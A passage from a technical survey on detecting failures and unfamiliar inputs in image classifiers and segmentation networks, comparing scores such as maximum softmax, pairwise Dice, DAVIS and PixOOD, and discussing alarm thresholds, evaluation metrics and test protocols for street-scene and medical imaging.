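They used the *area under the risk–coverage curve* (AURC), where lower is better. Images are accepted one at a time, from most to least confident, and AURC is the average of the error rates among the accepted images at each step. Suppose the classifier gets one of four images wrong. If that image has the lowest confidence, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and AURC is 0.06. If it has the highest, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and AURC is 0.52.

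AURC also depends on how many mistakes the classifier makes, and some detectors change the classifier's answers. On CIFAR-10, for example, ConfidNet ranked mistakes better than dropout did, but the classifier made fewer mistakes with dropout and had a slightly lower AURC.

The table gives some of the results for convolutional networks, multiplied by 1,000. Every image of a new class counts as an error, so the last two rows have high values even for a good detector.

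| Test images | Maximum softmax | Softmax averaged over dropout | ConfidNet | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, familiar | 62 | 53 | 143 | 90 |
| Tissue samples, familiar | 10.1 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 70 | 67 | 73 | 88 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 290 | 312 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 312 | 311 | 321 | 318 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from TinyImageNet | 321 | 318 | 285 | 270 |

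No method beat the softmax baselines across all kinds of shift. ConfidNet halved AURC on the tissue samples but more than doubled it on the wildlife photographs, so its success on one dataset is a poor guide to its performance on another. The maximum logit and the Mahalanobis distance did best mainly on new classes very different from the known ones. The maximum logit was clearly worse than softmax at catching mistakes on familiar CIFAR-100 images, so someone who chooses it to detect unfamiliar images may miss more mistakes on familiar ones.

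Rounding can also make the softmax baseline look worse than it is. In 32-bit arithmetic, the top softmax value becomes exactly 1 once its logit leads the others by about 17, so all such images get the same confidence score. With a vision transformer, this happened to 82% of CIFAR-10 images and lowered the AUROC for catching mistakes from 94.9% to 85.9%. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers or dividing them by a temperature before applying softmax.

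### When features do better than the output

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) later used the same basic procedure with more feature-based scores. They tested about 20 scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer, training or fine-tuning each on four datasets with 10 to 200 classes. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far by how much their images differed from the training images according to CLIP. They used a statistical test on the scores' ranks to find the group of best methods in each setting.

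| What to detect | Best with the convolutional network | Best with the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near unfamiliar images | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Middle and far unfamiliar images | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

NNGuide uses the training images with the most similar features. fDBD measures the distance from an image's features to the boundaries between classes, and CTM measures the angle between those features and the ones typical of a class. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient computed from the output. Kernel PCA summarises the features of familiar images and measures how well the summary can reconstruct a new image's features.

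Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference between the networks to *neural collapse*, in which training tends to pull all the features of a class towards their mean. If every familiar truck has nearly the same features, an image whose features fall between the class means stands out. Collapse was strong in the convolutional network trained on 200 classes, where CTM and NNGuide did well. It was weaker in the transformer, which kept more of the varied features from its pretraining, so the distance to a class mean was less informative.

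The ranks don't measure how much better the winning scores are, and the transformer may have seen some of the "unfamiliar" categories during pretraining. The result for ordinary mistakes is more convincing because it agrees with the 2022 comparison, although the two share a procedure and so aren't fully independent. Dropout's value also varied. In the best configurations, it lowered a measure related to AURC by 6% on the 200-class dataset but raised it by 16% on CIFAR-10.

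Two medical studies that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise seem to conflict, but they tested detectors on different tasks. Bungert and colleagues (2023) tried to detect classification mistakes on skin photographs, chest X-rays, microscope images and lung scans, and found that none of the more elaborate scores consistently beat the maximum softmax probability. Gutbrod and colleagues (2025) tried to detect unfamiliar images in 14 medical datasets, and found that feature-based methods beat output-based ones in most cases.

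### Recovering what averaging discards

Many image classifiers compute a map before they produce their single answer. Each *channel* of the last feature layer responds to some pattern and has a value for every position in the image. The network then averages each channel's values across positions, so only one number per channel reaches the final layer.

This can hide large differences. A channel with values of 2, 2, 2 and 2 at four positions has the same average as one with 8, 0, 0 and 0. Their maximums are 2 and 8, and their standard deviations are 0 and 3.5. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, put this information back by replacing each channel's average μ with

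μ + γσ,

where σ is the standard deviation across positions and γ is a constant. With γ = 0.5, the two channels get values of 2 and 3.7. An existing score, such as energy or the distance to the nearest training images, then uses these new features. The original features still determine the class, so accuracy doesn't change. Choosing γ requires no unfamiliar images, because Hassan and colleagues tune it on familiar images with added noise.

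The networks were trained on ImageNet and tested on five sets of unfamiliar images. The table shows the average share of these images that passed as normal, at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images.

| Network | Maximum softmax | Best earlier method | DAVIS | Same score without DAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 61.3% | 49.6% | 37.2% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.1% | 47.0% | 39.4% | 67.2% |
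| ResNet-50 | 65.5% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 24.8% |

DAVIS helped much more with the two newer networks, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, than with ResNet-50, where the gain was only two percentage points (about 8% as a relative reduction, which is how Hassan and colleagues report it). Unfamiliar images that resemble ImageNet classes remained difficult to detect. With Swin-B, 59% of them still passed as normal, down from 79% with the best earlier method.

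A variant that uses each channel's maximum instead was less reliable. It did best on several CIFAR tests, but on ConvNeXt-B it missed 80.7% of the unfamiliar images, more than the same score missed without DAVIS.

DAVIS adds less than 0.1% to the computation of ResNet-50 and has no detector to train, so it is easy to try on a classifier that is already trained. It doesn't work on early vision transformers, which don't average over positions. It also measures only how unevenly a pattern occurs in the image, not its shape or location. For example, a channel with values 8, 0, 0 and 0 gets the same result as one with 0, 0, 8 and 0.

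### Turning a medical scan into one alarm

A hospital that uses a network to segment an organ or tumour in a scan may need only a single verdict on whether a person should check the result. The usual shortcut is to average the uncertainty of all the pixels.

Averaging pixel uncertainty over an image gives lower scores to images with small objects, because uncertainty is high along outlines and small objects have shorter ones. Suppose three networks each outline a lesion of 100 pixels, in three places that don't overlap. Each of these 300 pixels has an average lesion probability of 1/3 and an entropy of 0.64, for a total of 191. In another image of the same size, the networks agree on an organ 100 pixels wide and 100 high, except at its 396 border pixels, which each have an entropy of 0.69, for a total of 274. The organ image therefore has the higher average, even though the networks disagree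 completely about where the lesion is.

Guarino and colleagues point out that another simple score, the average of only the pixel uncertainties above a threshold, can fall when uncertainty rises. If two pixels have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the score is 0.9. Raising the 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the score to 0.75.

They also tested summaries that depend on where the uncertainty is, such as the share in areas with many edges. This share separated real street scenes from the video-game scenes they had trained the network on. These summaries generally did better than those based only on the amount of uncertainty, but none was best on all ten datasets.

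### Comparing whole outlines

The three networks' disagreement about the lesion is obvious if one compares their outlines instead of their pixels. The *Dice score* measures the overlap of two regions A and B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where |A| is the number of pixels in A. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions with no pixels in common. *Pairwise Dice* is the average over all pairs of ensemble members, of which five members form ten. In the example, it is 0 for the lesion. For the organ, it is at least 0.98 even if one network includes the whole border and another leaves it out.

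In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues compared this score with averaged entropy, learned detectors and several other methods. They used 3D scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and lungs with Covid-19, and a simplified 2D brain tumour dataset. Most test sets included conditions that differed from those in training, such as scanners from other manufacturers or patients from other hospitals. They trained 25 networks per dataset to check how much the results varied. Their main measure was again AURC, but they replaced the error rate with one minus the Dice score between the prediction and the correct outline.

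Pairwise Dice between five separately trained networks was consistently the best method and often came close to a perfect ranking. On the kidney and Covid-19 scans, its AURC was more than 0.1 lower than that of a single network's averaged entropy, which means the accepted scans had a Dice score more than 0.1 higher, averaged over all thresholds. Part of this gain comes from the ensemble's better segmentations. But pairwise Dice also beat every way of summarising the same ensemble's pixel entropy, so comparing outlines also helps.

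The ranking stayed much the same when Zenk and colleagues repeated the comparison with a quality measure based on the distance between outlines. They did this because the winner measures confidence with Dice, so measuring quality with Dice as well might seem to favour it.

Learned detectors ranked next on some datasets and failed on others. One was a neural network that estimated the Dice score from the scan and the predicted outline. It often ranked third but did much worse on the Covid-19 and prostate scans. Another type used a random forest to combine features of the uncertainty map. Five simple features, including the predicted object's size and number of separate pieces, worked at least as well as a large standard set of image features. These models improved on averaged entropy on most datasets but failed badly on the prostate scans, which had only 26 training cases. Pairwise Dice requires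 no examples of failures, which helps when annotated scans are scarce.

The Mahalanobis distance was the best method on most datasets for recognising scans from changed conditions, but it wasn't among the best at finding bad segmentations. The two tasks differ because a network can still segment a scan from an unfamiliar hospital well.

Pairwise Dice works well on these scans, while the pixel-level scores of ensembles do poorly on street images. One reason for the difference is that a small shift in a border can raise pixel scores a lot but barely changes the overlap of two large regions. Another is that every scan in these tests should contain a known structure, so the networks are all trying to outline the same thing, whereas a sofa on the road has no correct outline among the known classes.

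Structure in the output is therefore worth using when a failure would change the shape, position or number of predicted regions. Such failures are common in medical segmentation but can't happen when the output is a single class label. For a classifier that gives only a label, the maximum softmax probability is a reasonable choice for catching mistakes, and a feature-based score is worth adding if very unfamiliar images are likely. For segmentation, dropout produces a set of outlines with less compute than an ensemble. Pairwise Dice between 5 or 10 dropout passes through one network was a close second in Zenk and colleagues' comparison.

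Agreement between outlines still can't reveal an error that all the networks share. In one kidney scan, all the ensemble members marked tissue outside the kidneys and an extra kidney that didn't exist, so pairwise Dice didn't flag the error. If every member misses a tumour completely, there are no outlines to compare, and the formula gives 0/0.

The same problem arises when one network segments two scans of the same patient. In *IMPACT-Seg*, Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline 126 anatomical structures in several types of scan. Its outlines had an average Dice agreement of 0.88 between ordinary CT scans and the lower-quality CT scans taken during radiotherapy, and 0.79 between CT and MRI. Hémon and colleagues always report accuracy alongside agreement, because the network can make the same mistake on both scans. Poor alignment between the scans can also lower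 agreement when both segmentations are right.

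## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

Every detector produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise the alarm. Most of the results so far use metrics that don't require this choice. AUROC and AUPRC cover all thresholds, and FPR95 takes its threshold from the labelled anomalies in the test set, which aren't available when a car meets a new object. *OOD-RL-Bench* points out that a detector in use works at a single threshold.

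A round number such as 0.5 is a poor alarm threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) tested two small networks that detect fire and smoke in camera images. At a threshold of 0.5, the first missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the second missed 8.4%. Reducing the misses to 5% required a threshold of about 0.28 for the first and 0.42 for the second.

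### Using familiar data, sample anomalies or both

A method called conformal prediction can set a threshold from familiar data, given a limit α on false alarms, such as 5%. It scores N normal examples that the network hasn't trained on, sorts the scores from low to high, and uses the score at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 examples and a limit of 5%, that is the 950th score. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this rule, which assumes that the new example is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and only 50 of those are above the threshold.

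The rule needs no anomalies, but it does not measure how many the alarm will miss. The limit on the false-alarm rate also holds only on average over possible sets of examples. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) calculates that with 1,000 examples and a target of 4%, the actual rate has about a 90% chance of being between 3% and 5%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) makes the threshold slightly stricter, so the rate stays below the limit with a chosen probability.

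For street images, it makes sense to treat each whole image as one example, because neighbouring pixels are too similar to count as separate examples. The rule can use the highest score in each image. At ten images per second, a 5% limit allows a false alarm every two seconds. One false alarm per hour means one in 36,000 images, and the rule needs at least 35,999 normal images to set that threshold. These should come from many different drives, since successive frames are nearly the same.

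Sandireddy instead sets the threshold from n sample anomalies and a limit α on the miss rate. The threshold is the k-th lowest anomaly score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 199 anomalies and a 5% limit, it is the tenth-lowest score. With fewer than 19 anomalies at that limit, k is zero and every image has to raise the alarm. In 200 random splits of the fire images, the average miss rate stayed within limits of 10%, 5% and 1%. In their simplest version, the two alarms went off on 2.3% and 1.4% of normal images at the 5% limit, and on 9.2% and 6.9% at the 1% limit.

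This method assumes that future anomalies resemble the samples, which is hard to defend for objects nobody has thought of. It can fail even for a known category. The 5% limit held overall, but both alarms missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke. Some images scored zero because the network detected nothing in them, so no useful threshold could catch them.

A threshold may also have to satisfy limits on both misses and false alarms. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which concerns alarms for robots, tests candidate thresholds against both limits and issues no threshold if none passes. It uses a binomial test so that a bad threshold is unlikely to pass by luck. For example, a detector that misses 5% of objects has a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching 59 independently chosen objects in a row, so catching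 all 59 is reasonable evidence of a miss rate below 5%. Similar evidence for a 1% limit requires catching 299 out of 299.

### How PixOOD calibrates its score

PixOOD builds the limit on false alarms into its score. Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025), in *PixOOD*, describe each small patch of an image by two numbers. One is the logit of a class, and the other is the distance from the patch's features to the nearest of up to 1,000 typical feature vectors for that class. They fit a normal distribution to the familiar patches in this two-dimensional space. They have no data on anomalies, so they assume a very broad distribution for them. The ratio

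r(z) = p(z | familiar) / p(z | anomaly)

is low when a patch z looks unfamiliar.

The decision rule comes from a classical result by Neyman and Pearson. If both distributions are correct, the rule that misses the fewest anomalies while wrongly flagging at most a share ε of familiar patches is to flag every patch with r below a fixed value. PixOOD then replaces r with the score 1 − ε(r), where ε(r) is the share of familiar patches that a threshold at r would flag. A score of 0.98 means that 2% of familiar patches are at least as unusual, so an alarm threshold of 0.95 should flag 5% of familiar patches.

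That rate comes from a distribution fitted to the training images, so it can be wrong if the distribution fits poorly or the new images are different. Vojíř and colleagues report average precision, FPR95 and F1, but none of these shows whether an alarm at 0.95 flags 5% of the normal pixels on a new road. A usable street alarm also needs a much lower rate, which depends on the extreme tail of the fitted distribution, where errors in the fit matter most.

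PixOOD can calibrate each class separately or all classes together. Separate calibration aims for the same false-alarm rate in every class. With joint calibration, the alarm could flag every pixel of a class that makes up 1% of the data and still meet a 5% limit overall. But joint calibration works better on whole scenes. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, its FPR95 was 25.0%, compared with 53.4% for separate calibration over all classes. On the obstacle track, a version that used only the road and sidewalk scores had the lowest FPR95, at 0.30%, compared with 0.50% for joint calibration.

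*OoDDINO* addresses a different weakness, that normal scores vary across an image. It draws boxes around likely anomalies and learns one threshold for inside the boxes and another for outside. On RoadAnomaly, treating everything outside the boxes as normal raised an existing detector's FPR95 from 17.7% to 28.5%, partly because the boxes missed some anomalies. Using two thresholds instead lowered it to 12.6%, and improving the boxes as well lowered it to 4.8%.

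### The arithmetic of rare anomalies

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still swamp the correct alarms. If a share π of the pixels is anomalous, and the alarm catches a share R of those and wrongly flags a share F of the normal ones, its precision is

Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π)).

In Lost and Found, about 0.7% of the scored pixels are anomalous. A million scored pixels therefore contain about 7,000 anomalous ones, and an alarm with 95% recall catches about 6,650 of them.

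| False positive rate | Normal pixels flagged | Share of flagged pixels that are anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 347,550 | 1.9% |
| 9% | 89,370 | 6.9% |
| 1% | 9,930 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 993 | 87% |

The rates of 35% and 9% are the FPR95 of Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk's network on Lost and Found before and after retraining for high entropy. Retraining removed three quarters of the false positives, but at the threshold that detects 95% of anomalous pixels, more than nine in ten flagged pixels would still be normal. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.67% for half of the flagged pixels to be anomalous.

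AUROC hides this problem because it weights all false positive rates from 0% to 100% equally, and rates below 0.67% make up less than a hundredth of that range. Suppose a detector ranks 1% of the normal pixels above all the anomalous ones and the other 99% below them. Its AUROC is 0.99, but if 0.7% of the pixels are anomalous, its average precision is 0.24. The same effect appears in real images from the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found set, where Liu and colleagues added their residual pattern learning (RPL) module and raised AUROC from 93.7% to 99.4% and average precision from 16.1% to 70.6%.

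Precision also depends on how common anomalies are in the test set. In the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, about 14% of the scored pixels are anomalous. With 95% recall and a 9% false positive rate, 64% of the flagged pixels there would be anomalous instead of 6.9%. Average precision from that track therefore can't be compared directly with that from Lost and Found.

One can also limit the share of alarms that are false, instead of the share of normal inputs flagged. In simulations in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026), such a limit held when an input variable's average shifted or its spread grew. When the spread shrank, the share of false alarms tended to rise but stayed close to the limit.

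### When the measures disagree

As the ensemble results showed, AUPRC and FPR95 depend on different parts of the ranking, so a detector can beat another on one metric and lose on the other. Suppose an image has 100 anomalous and 10,000 normal pixels. Detector A gives 90 anomalous pixels the highest scores and everything else the same low score. Its AUPRC is about 90%, but it can't catch 95 anomalous pixels without flagging the whole image, so its FPR95 is 100%. Detector B scores 300 normal pixels highest, followed by all the anomalous ones. Its FPR95 is 3%, but its AUPRC is only about 14%.

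LR, a segment-level detector that Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues built on a general-purpose segmentation model, behaves like detector A. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) lists its results on Lost and Found. LR had the second-best AUPRC of 16 methods (83.7%) and the best segment-level F1 (72.6%), but its FPR95 was 100%. The FPR95 is probably so high because LR scores only the regions that the segmentation model outlines, so any object without an outline gets the lowest possible score. MEMOS showed a milder form of the same conflict between metrics on the Fishyscapes sets.

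Pixel measures give large objects more weight, so they can also differ from object counts. If one object covers 20,000 pixels and nine others cover 100 each, a detector that catches only the large one misses nine of the ten objects but has a pixel recall of 95.7%, enough to meet the 95% that FPR95 requires.

Chan and colleagues counted errors on the 388 obstacles in the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track. The counts below use their most lenient definition of a hit, an adjusted IoU above 0.25. The road inpainting detector redraws parts of the road from their surroundings and compares the result with the photograph.

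| Detector | AUPRC | FPR95 | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road inpainting | 52.6% | 47.1% | 79 | 580 |
| SynBoost | 70.3% | 3.1% | 133 | 352 |
| Entropy maximisation | 85.1% | 0.8% | 136 | 151 |

Road inpainting has the worst pixel scores but misses the fewest obstacles. It misses 57 fewer than entropy maximisation and raises 429 more false alarms, so at these thresholds it is the better of the two if a miss is more than about 7.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Entropy maximisation has the higher F1, which weighs both errors equally. Lowering its threshold might also reduce its misses to 79, the same as road inpainting, perhaps with fewer than road inpainting's 580 false alarms.

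When each missed object matters, the fairest way to compare detectors is to count the objects each one misses at the same number of false alarms per image, with small objects counted separately. AUPRC is useful for comparing scores before anyone has chosen a threshold. A high FPR95 is a good warning that a few anomalies are nearly impossible to detect.

### Changing the place, the camera and the light

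The most informative tests of changed conditions use ISSU, a 2025 benchmark of Indian street scenes that Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues introduced in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*. It has 3,436 training images, 980 test images from the same sources, and 1,140 labelled frames of video from a consumer dashcam. Training on Cityscapes instead of the Indian images tests a change of place, and evaluating on the video tests a change of camera. The results below are average precision / FPR95 in per cent, and include figures for PixOOD that Vojíř and colleagues added later. RbA and UNO were trained with example anomalies.

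| Detector | Pixels scored | No change | New place | New camera | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | All | 79.1 / 3.9 | 56.4 / 80.7 | 37.7 / 29.4 | 24.6 / 91.6 |
| UNO | All | 71.4 / 3.0 | 55.5 / 92.9 | 30.4 / 89.7 | 37.2 / 92.4 |
| PixOOD, joint calibration | All | 50.5 / 28.6 | 26.6 / 50.0 | 21.5 / 44.2 | 11.5 / 59.5 |
| RbA | Road only | 95.8 / 1.7 | 76.1 / 68.9 | 57.2 / 33.7 | 37.9 / 87.9 |
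| UNO | Road only | 94.0 / 1.2 | 66.3 / 90.8 | 56.1 / 92.3 | 49.1 / 90.5 |
| PixOOD, road and sidewalk | Road only | 93.1 / 4.3 | 92.3 / 5.1 | 83.1 / 10.1 | 84.3 / 10.8 |

RbA and UNO perform best when the training images come from the same roads as the test images, and much worse otherwise. PixOOD's performance barely changes with location when only the road is scored. This suggests that what a model learns from Cityscapes about the appearance of road carries over to India, but not what it learns about the whole scene.

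The very high FPR95 values come from the hardest anomalous pixels. After the change of place, RbA still caught 78.9% of the anomalous pixels at a false positive rate of 5%, down from 95.9%. Catching 95% required flagging most of the image. At that threshold, removing the labels of flagged pixels lowered the network's mean IoU from 57.5% to 11.9%.

The effect of the camera is harder to isolate because the video also shows different scenes and has a smaller share of anomalous pixels, 1.2% instead of 2.2%. The smaller share would lower average precision even if the detector worked equally well, but it doesn't explain the rise in FPR95.

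Poor light had a similar effect. When only the conditions changed, from clear daylight to night, rain, fog or dawn light, RbA's average precision on the static images fell from 79.6% to 75.4%, but its FPR95 rose from 3.4% to 74.4%. Average precision alone would make the detector look almost unaffected.

ISSU doesn't test whether a threshold set under one condition works under another, because FPR95 uses a new threshold for each test set. A threshold chosen in daylight might miss more objects at night, raise more false alarms, or both. The closest test is in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which detects images altered to mislead a classifier. A threshold set for 5% false alarms on 5,000 normal images flagged 5.58% of another 5,000. The rate stayed close to 5% when brightness or contrast changed slightly, but heavy pixelation and noise caused too many false alarms. The paper concludes that choosing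 the threshold requires normal images from the new setting. Street-scene detectors still need a test like this.

*MIRTO* (2026), a test procedure for brain scans, includes a useful measure called the *threshold-transfer gap*. This is the result quality with a threshold matched to the test scans, minus the result quality with the threshold chosen beforehand.

The gap is likely to be larger when only a narrow range of thresholds works. If one detector scores all normal pixels 0.1 and all anomalous ones 0.9, almost any threshold separates them. If another scores them 0.49 and 0.51, a small shift makes the alarm unreliable, although both detectors have a perfect AUROC. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) therefore plots both error rates against the threshold and averages the areas under the two curves. Lower is better, and the first detector gets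 0.1 while the second gets 0.49.

### Signs of a flattering result

Excluding part of an image from scoring can greatly change the result. In the earlier comparison with LARAD, PixOOD's average precision of 96.4% on RoadAnomaly and 93.6% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found was measured only on the road. On whole images, the same version reaches 42.0% and 9.6%, and joint calibration reaches 84.1% and 69.4%. This explains why PixOOD seemed to do so well on RoadAnomaly and so badly on the anomaly track. If LARAD's figures cover whole images, as is usual on these datasets, the comparison was unfair to LARAD.

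Ignoring everything off the ground can also make a detector worse. Liu and colleagues describe a detector whose AUPRC on the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found images rose from 39.4% to 69.4% when it did this. But on Static, where some anomalies are not on the ground, its FPR95 rose from 15.4% to 100%.

Test results are also suspect when the anomalies resemble the training examples, which is why Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes Static out of their survey. They also criticise SegmentMeIfYouCan for using the test labels to choose the threshold for its object counts, and for setting a minimum region size, which discards small detections and hides scattered false alarms.

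A strong base network can inflate the scores of an added module as much as those of a retrained detector. The RPL module's average precision on Fishyscapes Lost and Found was 48.5% with the small MobileNet network and 70.6% with WideResNet38.

It often matters too when a paper omits its detector's running time. PixOOD takes about 4.7 seconds to process a two-megapixel image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. Skipping the step that enlarges the feature maps reduces this to 1.2 seconds, which is still too slow for a moving car. It also lowers average precision on the road from 94.8% to 92.1%, averaged over three test sets.

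### A test protocol

1. Write down what counts as an anomaly, which part of the image the alarm covers, and how many misses and false alarms are acceptable.
2. Divide the recordings into sets for training, threshold setting and testing. Keep each drive in one set, and keep some types of anomaly for the test alone.
3. Run the maximum logit on the same base network as a baseline.
4. Set the threshold from normal images, check it on sample anomalies and then leave it fixed. If no threshold meets both limits, reject the detector.
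5. Count missed objects and false alarms per image on the test set, separately for small and large objects. Add AUPRC and FPR95 to allow comparison with published results.
6. Repeat the counts with the same threshold at night, in rain, with another camera and in another place. Then recalibrate on normal images from each setting and record how much that helps.
7. Test known objects in the wrong place separately.
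8. Measure the running time on the hardware that the car will use, and the mean IoU that remains when flagged pixels lose their labels.
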